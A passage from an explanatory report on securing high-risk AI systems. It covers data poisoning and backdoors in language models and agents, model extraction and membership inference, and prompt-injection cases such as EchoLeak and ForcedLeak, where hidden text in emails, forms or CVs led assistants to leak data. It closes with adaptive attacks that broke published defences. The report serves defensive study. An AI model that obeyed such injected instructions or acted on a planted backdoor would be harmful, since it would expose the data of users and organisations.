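Souly and colleagues found much the same in *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. This result is probably more relevant to high-risk systems, because a provider of recruitment software is more likely to fine-tune someone else's model than to train its own. If its set of past applications were poisoned, adding clean examples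 would not reduce the risk much.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless outcome, and the team did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, though further training on clean text did weaken a related backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both limitations in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a harmful command.

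When the trigger was one that occurs naturally in a user's request and 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests. The middle model did so on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. With a rare trigger that the attacker had to place in the agent's input, the largest model's figure was 10.5%.

However, 0.1% of the text was about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 documents, the attack with the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. So a few hundred documents can plant a simple behaviour, but it seems to take far more to plant a harmful action that works often. The experiment does not show whether the number of documents required stays constant as the data grows, because all the models trained on the same amount of text.

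Poisoned training data can also lower a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted random parts of the training text and found that the damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share. Simple theory predicts a power of 2, so removing nine tenths of the corruption would remove 99% of the damage. The measured power was not a whole number, and a simplified model that the paper solves exactly gives powers below 2. With a power of 0.5, for instance, the same clean-up would remove only 68% of the damage.

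### Filtering data and inspecting models

Filters that remove poisoned training data usually look for records that differ from the rest, so they can miss poison written to resemble ordinary data. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) tested a filter that scores the similarity of samples and removes those past a threshold. The scores of the clean and poisoned samples overlapped so much that no threshold separated them well. The poison that Hu and colleagues used was ordinary prose, which is also hard for a filter to detect.

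Filtering is even harder when an attack needs only a small number of poisoned documents. If a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who publishes 25,000 of them can expect 250 to get through. If the filter also wrongly discards 1% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in the 2025 study, it removes 2.6 billion clean tokens along with about 420,000 poisoned ones.

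*TraceGuard* (2026) tests a filter for mixed images and text against adaptive attacks and reports that some vulnerabilities remain. It also measures how much clean data is removed, since the filter may remove more from some sources than from others. A provider of a recruitment tool should measure this too, because a filter that looks for unusual records may discard those of applicants with unusual careers.

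Other defences inspect the finished model. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that try to reconstruct possible triggers, and others that remove the parts of a network that stay inactive on clean inputs, then retrain the rest. At run time, a system can distort an input heavily and check whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, a trigger may be forcing it.

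Model poisoning, or tampering with a pre-trained model, is harder for these methods to handle. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most tests of defences assume an outsider who can poison at most 5% of the data, whereas a dishonest model builder can poison all of it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such a builder can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. For some kinds of model, this holds even if the tester can read every parameter.

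Quality tests do not reveal the backdoor either. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models in the 2026 experiments scored 58.5% on average, against 58.3% for a clean one. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend attention to where training data comes from and limits on what a deployed agent may do, which work even if nobody finds the backdoor.

### Protecting the training pipeline and the model file

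If a provider can't reliably detect poisoned data, it can at least apply least privilege to the people and programs that handle the training data. A contractor who labels loan records needs write access to a holding area, but not to the approved data set. The training program needs to read the approved set and write out a model, but not to change the data. A second person should approve each addition, and a log that contributors cannot edit should record who added what. If someone later finds 300 suspicious records, the provider can use the log to trace their source.

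These limits offer little protection against poisoned text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Publishers often distribute web-scale data sets as lists of web addresses, and whoever later controls an address can change what is there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could use this method to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million images, for about $60.

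Cryptographic hashes prevent this substitution. A *hash* is a short string that software computes from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the string. The publisher lists a hash beside each address, and the provider discards any download whose hash does not match. The provider also loses some good data, because pictures that a legitimate site has resized fail the check.

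A *digital signature* extends this protection to the list itself. The publisher signs the list of hashes with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that it came from the publisher and that nobody has altered it. Model developers can sign files of weights (the model's numerical parameters) in the same way. The provider should check the signature when it downloads the model and each time it loads it, because someone could replace the file after the download.

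A signature shows who signed a file and that it has not changed since, but not that its contents are safe. If the 250 poisoned documents were already in the data when the publisher signed it, the signature will still be valid. The signature also becomes worthless if an attacker steals the private key.

Loading a model file can run an attacker's code. Many models come in a Python format called *pickle*, which stores an object's data along with instructions for rebuilding the object. An attacker can include instructions that run any program, and they take effect when the file is loaded, before anyone uses the model. Scanners look for dangerous instructions but miss some. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models with malicious code that had got past the scanner on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models.

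A format that has no place for instructions is safer. *Safetensors*, for example, stores only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, instead offers a restricted way of loading pickle files. In April 2025 its developers disclosed a flaw, already fixed in version 2.6, that let a malicious file run code despite the restriction. A provider who must accept pickle files therefore has to keep the library up to date. Neither approach detects a backdoor in the weights, because a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers.

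### Membership inference and differential privacy

Nolte and colleagues read Article 15(5) as covering the theft of model weights and other sensitive information. *Membership inference* is a confidentiality attack in which someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. Models tend to make more confident predictions about records they were trained on, so an attacker who can send queries may be able to tell. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, learning that a person's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis.

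Some systems hide their confidence scores to stop attackers from working out whether a record was in the training data. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) that the model's answers alone can be enough. The attacker repeatedly makes small changes to the record and measures how much it must change before the answer does. Records the model was trained on usually need a larger change.

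*Differential privacy* limits what any attacker can learn, whatever the method. It requires that adding or removing one record barely changes how likely each possible trained model is. For two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, a training method M and any set S of possible results:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget (not the limit on pixel changes in adversarial training), and smaller values give stronger protection. The term δ is a small allowance for cases where the main bound fails. It should be far below one divided by the number of records, because otherwise a method that publishes one record at random could satisfy the definition.

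The bound on an attacker follows directly. Let S be all the results that would lead the attacker to declare "this record was in the data". The left side is then the *true-positive rate*, the share of real members the attacker identifies, and the probability on the right is the *false-positive rate*, the share of non-members the attacker wrongly accuses:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

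When ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an attacker who wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members can identify at most 2.72 × 1% + 0.001%, or about 2.7%, of the members. If half of the candidates were in the data, at most 73% of the attacker's "member" labels would be correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

The bound weakens quickly as ε grows. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so at a false-positive rate of 1% the formula limits the true-positive rate only to 2,981%, which has no effect because a rate cannot exceed 100%. Real attacks usually perform much worse than the bound permits, so a model trained with ε = 8 may still resist them well, but the provider would then be relying on tests rather than on the guarantee.

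Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing the training steps. The software calculates how each record would adjust the model, scales down any adjustment above a fixed size, sums the adjustments and adds random noise. The scaling limits each record's effect on the model, and the noise hides the small effect that remains.

The noise added in differentially private training makes the model less accurate. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) reports 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, about 13 points below the ordinary model on RobustBench. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained with ε = 2, and described its performance as similar to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Starting from a pretrained model considerably reduces the loss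 of accuracy, but the privacy guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning records.

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) also found that differential privacy reduced accuracy more for groups with few examples in the training data. The noise that hides one person's record also hides patterns that only a few people share. A provider of a credit-scoring system should therefore check accuracy for each group before choosing ε.

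A buyer should also ask what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers each hospital visit with ε = 1 and a patient has made ten visits, the guarantee for that patient is only ε = 10. Coding errors can weaken the guarantee further, but testers can use the inequality to catch some of them. If they correctly identify 20% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, ε must be at least ln(20), or about 3, so a claim of ε = 1 is false. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) used such a test to show that a published implementation did not meet its stated guarantee.

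### Inversion and extraction

In *model inversion*, the attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct information about its training data. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart recovered recognisable faces from a face-recognition model using only a person's name and access to the model (*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, 2015). Language models can also repeat passages from their training text, particularly ones that occurred many times, so removing duplicates from the text before training makes this less likely.

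Differential privacy limits the recovery of individual records, but not inferences from general patterns. If a model has learned that a certain drug dose usually goes with a certain genetic variant, an attacker who knows a patient's dose can guess the variant, even if the patient was never in the training data. To prevent that, the provider would have to withhold the prediction or restrict who can request it.

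In *model extraction*, an attacker queries a model and uses the answers to build a substitute. Simple models are easy to copy. Suppose a credit scorer multiplies each of 20 facts about a borrower by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into an exact probability of default. The scorer has 21 unknown numbers, and each query gives one equation, so 21 well-chosen queries reveal the whole model. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated such attacks on commercial services. It also showed that attackers could still copy models when the services withheld their probabilities, although this took many more queries.

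Large models are harder to copy in full. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

Providers can make model extraction harder by rounding the scores a model returns, limiting the number of queries and watching for unusual patterns. These measures don't prevent extraction, since an attacker can spread queries over many accounts and a legitimate customer may also send thousands. Differential privacy doesn't help, because it protects the training records and not the weights.

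A stolen copy of the model also lets the attacker prepare adversarial examples offline, where the provider's monitoring can't detect failed attempts. A provider that tests its defences only against attackers who lack the model is therefore relying on nobody copying it.

### How well the defences hold

| Defence | Attack | Status | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | Adversarial examples | Guaranteed within stated limits | Changes smaller than R, with high probability; the answer may still be wrong |
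| Differentially private training | Membership inference and recovery of individual records | Guaranteed within stated limits | Weak when ε is large; depends on what counts as a record and on correct code |
| Signed data and weights | Changes after signing | Guaranteed within stated limits | The private key must stay secret; earlier poison passes the check |
| File formats that store only numbers | Malicious code in model files | Guaranteed within stated limits | The loading software must be free of exploitable bugs; backdoors in the weights remain |
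| Adversarial training | Adversarial examples | Supported by adaptive tests | At best 73.71% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10; lower for larger changes |
| The *TraceGuard* filter | Poisoned images and text | Partly supported by adaptive tests | Its developers report remaining vulnerabilities and the loss of some clean data |
| Obstructing the attacker's calculation | Adversarial examples | Broken | Four published defences score 0% to 1.4% on RobustBench |
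| Filtering by a similarity threshold | Poisoned training data | Broken | Scores of clean and poisoned samples overlapped |
| Hiding confidence scores | Membership inference and extraction | Broken | Attackers can work from the answers alone, with more queries |

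## Where the trust boundaries lie in a system built on a language model

Access controls and signatures can protect training data and model files from outsiders, but they cannot keep outsiders' text out of a system built to read it. A CV-ranking tool, for example, has to accept text from applicants. Its designers therefore need to decide what that text may influence and put a check at every point where it could influence anything else.

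### A recruitment assistant and its boundary map

Suppose a supermarket chain uses an AI assistant to hire store managers. Applicants upload their CVs through a web form and fill in a few fields, which go into an applicant database. A recruiter types a request such as "rank the applicants for the Leeds job and invite the best five to interview". The assistant, a language model with tools, reads the CVs, queries the database, ranks the applicants and emails the invitations. It also keeps notes between sessions and can ask another company's agent to check references.

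To draw the boundaries, the designer lists everything that can enter the model's input, works out who can write to each item, and decides how much authority those people should have over the assistant. A trust boundary lies wherever an item could affect something its writers have no authority over.

| Input | Who can write to it | Trust it deserves | Check where it meets something more trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
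| Standing instructions | The provider and the chain's administrators | Sets the assistant's limits | A second person approves each change |
| Recruiter's request | Recruiters | Chooses a task within those limits | Software confirms the login and the recruiter's own right to the records |
| Text the recruiter pastes in | Whoever first wrote it | Information only | Software keeps it apart from the request and treats it like a CV |
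| CVs and cover letters | Applicants, and the authors of any templates they copied | Information about that applicant only | Software stops CV text from choosing a tool, an email's recipient or another applicant's record |
| Database records | Applicants, through the form, and recruiters | Information only | Software limits each query to the current vacancy and treats applicants' free text like a CV |
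| Tool descriptions | The tool's maker | Explains how to call that tool | Staff read the description before installation and after every update |
| Tool results | Whoever can write to the source behind the tool | The same as the source | Software checks the format and records the source |
| Stored notes | The assistant, and anyone whose text it had read | No more than the least trusted text behind the note | Software stores the sources with each note |
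| Messages from the reference-checking agent | The other company, former employers, and anyone else whose text that agent read | Information about references | Software confirms the sender and refuses requests outside its role |

The model processes all these inputs together, so the most important check comes after the model, when its output becomes a tool call.

"Trust" in the table means authority over the assistant, not secrecy. An applicant's home address should have no authority, but the chain must still keep it from other applicants. The chain must therefore keep the database's contents from strangers and also prevent text that strangers wrote in it from steering the assistant.

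The ranking is harder to protect than the emails, since a CV is supposed to influence it. The designer can limit that influence by having the assistant score each CV in a separate session and ordinary software sort the scores. Hidden text in a CV could then raise that applicant's score, but it couldn't lower a rival's score directly or reach a rival's file.

### Why the model cannot be the boundary

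A language model calculates each new token from all the tokens before it. If the assistant reads forty CVs and then writes an email to one applicant, every word of the email may depend on any of the forty. Nobody can tell from the email that the other thirty-nine had no effect. The designer therefore has to give the output the lowest trust level of anything the model has read:

trust(output) = min(trust(input₁), …, trust(inputₙ))

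If the recruiter's request has a trust level of 3 and one CV has a level of 0, the output has a level of 0, however many reliable documents the model also read. The output may contain the most private information in the input, so access to it needs to be as restricted as access to that information.

*Design principles*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, reaches the same conclusion: "The agent itself is not a trust boundary." It recommends checking user inputs, stored memory, tool inputs and outputs, and messages between agents.

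A more capable model would not remove the problem, because an instruction's authority depends on who wrote it, which the words alone often don't reveal. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems built on language models, put several kinds of hostile text into CVs. One kind demanded a favourable decision outright, and another claimed that the organisation had waived the mandatory qualifications. A subtler kind described the exercise as a preliminary screening in which related experience was enough. A real recruiter could easily write that last instruction, so the system can identify it as unauthorised only if it can tell that the text came from a CV.

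Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* that more than 90% of the hidden injections in real CVs contained no explicit instruction to recognise. *ResumeShield* (2026) treats every method of hiding text as a way to exploit the same flaw, which is that an applicant's words reach the model as instructions. Visible text could exploit that flaw too, so looking for hidden text would help with these injections but would not be enough.

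A strict way to apply the minimum rule is to drop a model's privileges to those of any party whose information it processes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends this on the Centre's behalf. The idea comes from a discussion between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, an applicant may submit a CV and perhaps see her own record, so an assistant that has read her CV should be able to do no more than that. After reading forty CVs, it should have only the privileges that all forty applicants share, which is almost none. It could still show a recruiter its suggested ranking, but it could not query the database or send emails.

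### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a component that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Staff had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

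The operating system checked the request and allowed it because the compiler had permission to write to the directory, although the customer did not. According to Hardy, the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became unsafe only when staff added the permission for the statistics. A list of forbidden file names would have been a poor fix, because the directory held other sensitive files and staff could add more.

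Hardy's solution was a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The compiler would have one for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability to supply for it.

The recruitment assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It has database access and an email account so that it can work for recruiters, but it also reads text from applicants. If hidden text in a CV gets it to request a rival applicant's file, the database accepts the assistant's valid login and returns the file. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions someone has authorised, so security teams must also verify on whose behalf an agent is acting.

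Tymshare's programmers could specify in the code which authority each operation should use. A language model has no equivalent place for this, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He recommends limiting the damage it can do, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Capabilities can still help outside the model. When the recruiter selects an applicant, ordinary software could permit the email tool to send a single message to that applicant's address. The model would never have a general power to send emails, so an attacker could not use hidden text to misuse it.

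### Inputs that designers tend to miss

Most designers will recognize that a CV comes from outside the system, but they can more easily mistake other text for part of it, especially text that arrives through a tool the chain installed or an account the chain trusts.

**Tool descriptions.** The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and describes each one in words, and the agent's software adds those descriptions to the model's input. Chu warns that a malicious server can steal data by hiding instructions in the descriptions.

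A browser identifies the address a web page's code came from and limits what that code can do. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents usually have less reliable information about where an instruction came from, and no equally dependable way to confine it. Reviewing a description once is not enough, because its author may change it in an update.

**Tool results.** Even if the applicant database is secure, it can return hostile text that an applicant typed into a form. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Noma found a weakness of this kind, called ForcedLeak, in Salesforce's Agentforce. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, text from a public web form stayed in the customer database until an employee asked the agent to process the record. The agent then followed the instructions in the text and sent customer data to an outside server. The server's address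 was on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations, but the system did not check who controlled it. The researchers had bought the address for about five dollars after its registration lapsed.

**Stored memory.** Suppose the assistant reads a CV in March and notes that the chain accepts a certain certificate in place of experience. In May it treats the note as its own knowledge, and the CV is no longer in its input to show where the claim came from. *MINJA*, an attack described in Chu's survey, planted records in an agent's memory using only ordinary queries. Its injection success rate of 98.2% measures how often the records got into memory, not how much harm they did later.

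**Messages from other agents.** The reference-checking agent may prove its identity with a cryptographic key, but this shows only which agent sent the message. The message may still reflect hidden text in a former employer's letter, so the minimum rule applies across both companies' systems. Otherwise an attacker could raise a sentence's trust level by getting one agent to repeat it to another.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers generally treat the user's prompt as trusted. That assumption fails when a user pastes in someone else's text, such as when a recruiter copies an applicant's email into the request box and asks for a reply. The login shows that the recruiter submitted the text, but not that she wrote it or read all of it. A separate field for pasted material would help, but recruiters won't always use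 it, so the software should still check any important action that follows.

Wang and colleagues also note that most work treats the documents an agent retrieves as trusted, whereas they label such documents only "partially trusted". For the assistant, these would include the chain's hiring policies. If fifty employees can edit the policy folder, the policies should be trusted no more than the least careful of those employees.

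Wang and colleagues found that most existing tests give the agent a complete task in the prompt, which favours defences that suppress anything the agent reads afterwards. In practice, a recruiter might reasonably ask the assistant to answer whatever each applicant asks. Software can then limit the reply to certain topics and records, but the applicant's message must still have some influence on it.

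### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Mapping every trust boundary takes work, so practitioners have proposed shorter rules. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker who controls the content may be able to make such an agent send out the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

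Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated such attacks. Vendors usually responded by closing the route through which data could leak, but an agent may have many such routes. If it can load an image from the web or show the user a link to click, the address can carry stolen data. Removing the recruitment assistant's email tool would not be enough if its answers could still include images loaded from the web.

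Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check. The Rule of Two covers sabotage as well as theft, because to "change state" means to alter something outside the model, for instance by deleting a file.

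| Failure | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a CV makes the assistant email the database to a stranger | Covered | Covered |
| Hidden text makes it delete rivals' records | Missed | Covered |
| Hidden text makes it send a false job offer, using no private data | Missed | Missed |
| Hidden text moves its author to the top of the list the recruiter sees | Missed | Missed |
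| With no attacker involved, it invites the wrong applicants | Missed | Missed |

The false job offer shows a gap in Meta's reasoning. An offer emailed from the supermarket's real address could persuade someone to resign from their current job, even if the assistant had no access to private data. Yet an agent with A and C but not B satisfies the rule, and Meta says an injection would then have no meaningful impact.

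Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in a response. For a recruitment assistant, though, a misleading response can be the main harm. The system is high-risk under the AI Act because it ranks applicants, and a corrupted ranking can lead the company to reject a better applicant even if no data leaves the company.

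CVs also make the rule hard to apply, because they are both untrusted and private. An assistant that reads a batch of them has A and B, so it must give up C or work under supervision. Handling one CV per session reduces the risk, since the only private data in the input then belongs to the potential attacker.

One of Meta's suggestions for an email agent is to let it write only to trusted recipients. This works badly in recruitment, because the attacker may be an applicant, and the assistant is supposed to email applicants. A list of permitted addresses would not stop it from sending one applicant's file to another. The system would also have to control what the emails contain, perhaps by having ordinary software send a fixed invitation to the applicants the recruiter chose. The assistant could then rank CVs without an email tool.

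The rule also depends on what counts as a session. Meta requires a new session to have a fresh context window, so the model starts without the earlier text. If the assistant saves notes while reading CVs and loads them when it sends emails, the untrusted text returns and the second session also has property A. Meta does allow an agent's properties to change within a session. An agent might first browse the web and then access internal systems, as long as it loses the ability to communicate. It should also lose the ability to alter those systems, because the untrusted text is still in its input.

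Human approval can also fail, as in Meta's example of a user who blindly confirms a warning. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, similarly warns that approval steps can create an illusion of oversight. A recruiter who approves 200 routine emails may well miss the one with an extra attachment. Approval is more useful when the software reserves it for unusual actions and shows the recruiter exactly what will happen.

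Neither rule distinguishes an agent that can read one applicant's record from one that can read all of them. Both have access to private data, but the second could leak far more. Least privilege is still worth applying to an agent that passes either rule, and Meta describes its rule as a supplement to that principle.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chat history. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security reported a vulnerability in it, later called EchoLeak and catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. An outsider could email an employee hidden instructions, and Copilot might later retrieve the email while answering an ordinary question. Internal data could then leave the company without the employee clicking on anything.

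The system lacked a boundary between the outsider's email and the company's internal data. Only employees could put questions to Copilot, but the model received the email and the internal files in the same input, and no enforced rule stopped instructions in the email from controlling what Copilot did with the files. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) calls this an "LLM scope violation" and compares the model to a high-privilege program that lets a less privileged one use its privileges, which is known as a confused deputy.

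Ordinary access control did not help, because Copilot read only files that the employee was allowed to read. The email's author had no right to see them, but a system that checks permissions only by user cannot detect that difference.

Microsoft had protections in place, including a classifier for injected instructions and restrictions on links and image sources, but the researchers bypassed all of them. Ravia believes that no setting available to administrators could have prevented the attack. His company sold protection for AI systems, so it had an interest in presenting the problem as serious, but official assessments also found it serious. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the vulnerability 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

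Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and reported no known attacks on customers. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recommends keeping outside emails separate from internal documents and the user's question. One of its suggestions, tagging outside text and telling the model not to obey it, still relies on the model to comply. The paper also reports that Microsoft introduced options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. Those options restore an actual boundary because the email never enters the input, although Copilot may miss useful information.

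A related attack called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it had access to a user's Gmail account. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in August 2025. The request that carried the data out came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its staff's computers might not have seen it. A company that uses a hosted assistant therefore needs the provider to enforce the boundary, since the company may be unable to observe or block the traffic itself.

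### How often deployed systems lack these boundaries

There does not appear to be a 2026 survey of how many deployed systems lack these boundaries. Willison's list and the eleven attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues analyse show that several well-known products lacked them, but researchers publish the failures they find, and nobody knows how many other products they examined. The Frontier Model Forum's brief describes precautions that "some developers" take but does not give a number.

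Chu's survey suggests where protection is likely to be missing. It sorts attacks and defences into 28 categories by the part of the system involved and how long the attack takes to have an effect. Seven categories had no published defence, and three of those contained documented attacks. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that build up across sessions, so a provider can do well on all of them even if nobody has tested the assistant's memory. These counts cover published research, and companies may use defences they have not described.

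Zhang and colleagues found hidden injections in about 1% of CVs, a share that had risen noticeably over the previous one to two years. *ResumeShield* reports that their sample was roughly 200,000 real CVs from a commercial screening company. If each CV independently has a 1% chance of containing an injection, a vacancy with 200 applicants has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of receiving at least one. The true chance will vary between jobs, and many of these injections may fail, but a provider should still expect its recruitment assistant to read hostile text in ordinary use.

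## Training and filtering a model against injected instructions

If about one CV in a hundred contains a hidden injection, a recruitment assistant needs to read such a CV without following the hidden instructions. *Model-level defences* attempt this by changing the prompt, retraining the model or adding a classifier to detect hostile text. They often stop most known attacks. However, researchers who tailored their attacks to particular defences got past nearly all of them, and models released in 2026 still sometimes follow injected instructions in tests.

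### How the defences work

*PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences, sorts them into prevention, which aims to keep the model on its task even when its input contains an injected instruction, and detection, which aims to spot the instruction.

The easiest way to prevent injection is to mark the untrusted text. In *data isolation*, software puts the CV between tags such as `<data>` and `</data>`. *Spotlighting* also marks outside content, to help the model distinguish instructions it should not follow. *Prompt sandwiching* repeats the recruiter's request after the CV, so the model reads the real task last. A provider can add any of these without retraining the model, but the model may still follow instructions in the CV.

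Another approach is to train the model to rank instructions by their source. *Instruction Hierarchy*, which OpenAI used in its GPT-4o mini model, fine-tunes a model to put the provider's standing instructions above lower-priority text. If the standing instructions forbid sharing applicants' files and a CV contains an instruction to share one, the trained model should ignore that instruction.

StruQ and SecAlign train a model to treat instructions and data as separate channels. Software marks each channel with reserved tokens and strips those tokens from the data, so an applicant cannot insert them. StruQ fine-tunes the model on clean examples and on examples contaminated with injected instructions, teaching it to follow only instructions in the instruction channel. SecAlign pairs each contaminated example with two answers, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the injection, and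 trains the model to make the first more likely and the second less likely. The design resembles a parameterised database query, but a database enforces the separation, while the model only learns a tendency to respect it.

Detectors usually run beside the main model. PromptGuard, from Meta, is a small language model that classifies a text as harmless or hostile before the main model acts on it. Other classifiers check the main model's answer or its proposed tool calls. Three detectors use less obvious signals:

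- Attention Tracker measures how strongly the model draws on each part of its input. If its attention moves from the user's instruction to something in the data, the detector raises an alarm.
- Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably taken control of it.
- MELON runs the agent twice. In the second run it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from the tool's text and not from the user.

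### How AgentDojo measures security and usefulness

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a common test for agents. It simulates an office with email and a calendar, a bank account, a travel booking system and the messaging service Slack. The original version has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, each of which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. In an example from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the user wants a summary of unread emails, and the attacker wants the agent to send calendar entries to an outside server. The attack text appears where a stranger's text normally would, such as in the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending data or moving money, so the result does not depend on another model's judgement.

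The *attack success rate* is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. *Utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes, and testers can measure it with or without an attack. Testers need both figures because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but also a utility of zero.

AgentDojo also tests whether the agent can achieve the attacker's goals when a user openly asks for them. A less capable agent may look secure only because it fails at these tasks. If an agent can achieve 60% of the goals, an attack success rate of 30% means that the attack worked in about half the cases where it could have.

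The 2024 paper acknowledges that its attacks are relatively simple. Many tests of defences also rely on simple attacks, although an adaptive attacker would rewrite any text that failed. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers in their survey used automated search to improve the hostile text, but that researchers still evaluated defences mainly against hand-written templates.

### What a result of zero proves

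Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is about 3.0. For the 200 failed attempts in the earlier CV example, the bound is 1.5%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, a provider would need about 3,000 failed attempts.

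The attempts in a benchmark are rarely independent. AgentDojo builds its 629 cases from a much smaller number of tasks, and testers often use the same attack wording throughout. A model that resists that wording once will probably resist it again, so 629 failed attacks are weaker evidence of security than the formula's bound of about 0.5% suggests.

The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the sample. If 3,000 known texts fail, the bound of 0.1% is correct for those texts, but an attacker could still find an unknown text that works every time.

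### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined how misleading fixed tests had been. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the type of attack they thought most likely to work against each of twelve published defences.

In every attack, the attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each one comes to the goal, and uses the best to improve the next proposals. The team ran this loop in four ways. The first used the model's internal calculations to adjust the text. The second used reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes texts and learns from their scores. The third was an evolutionary search that keeps and mutates the best texts. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

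| Defence | Method | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt | Above 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains on separate channels | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to prefer safe answers | 96% |
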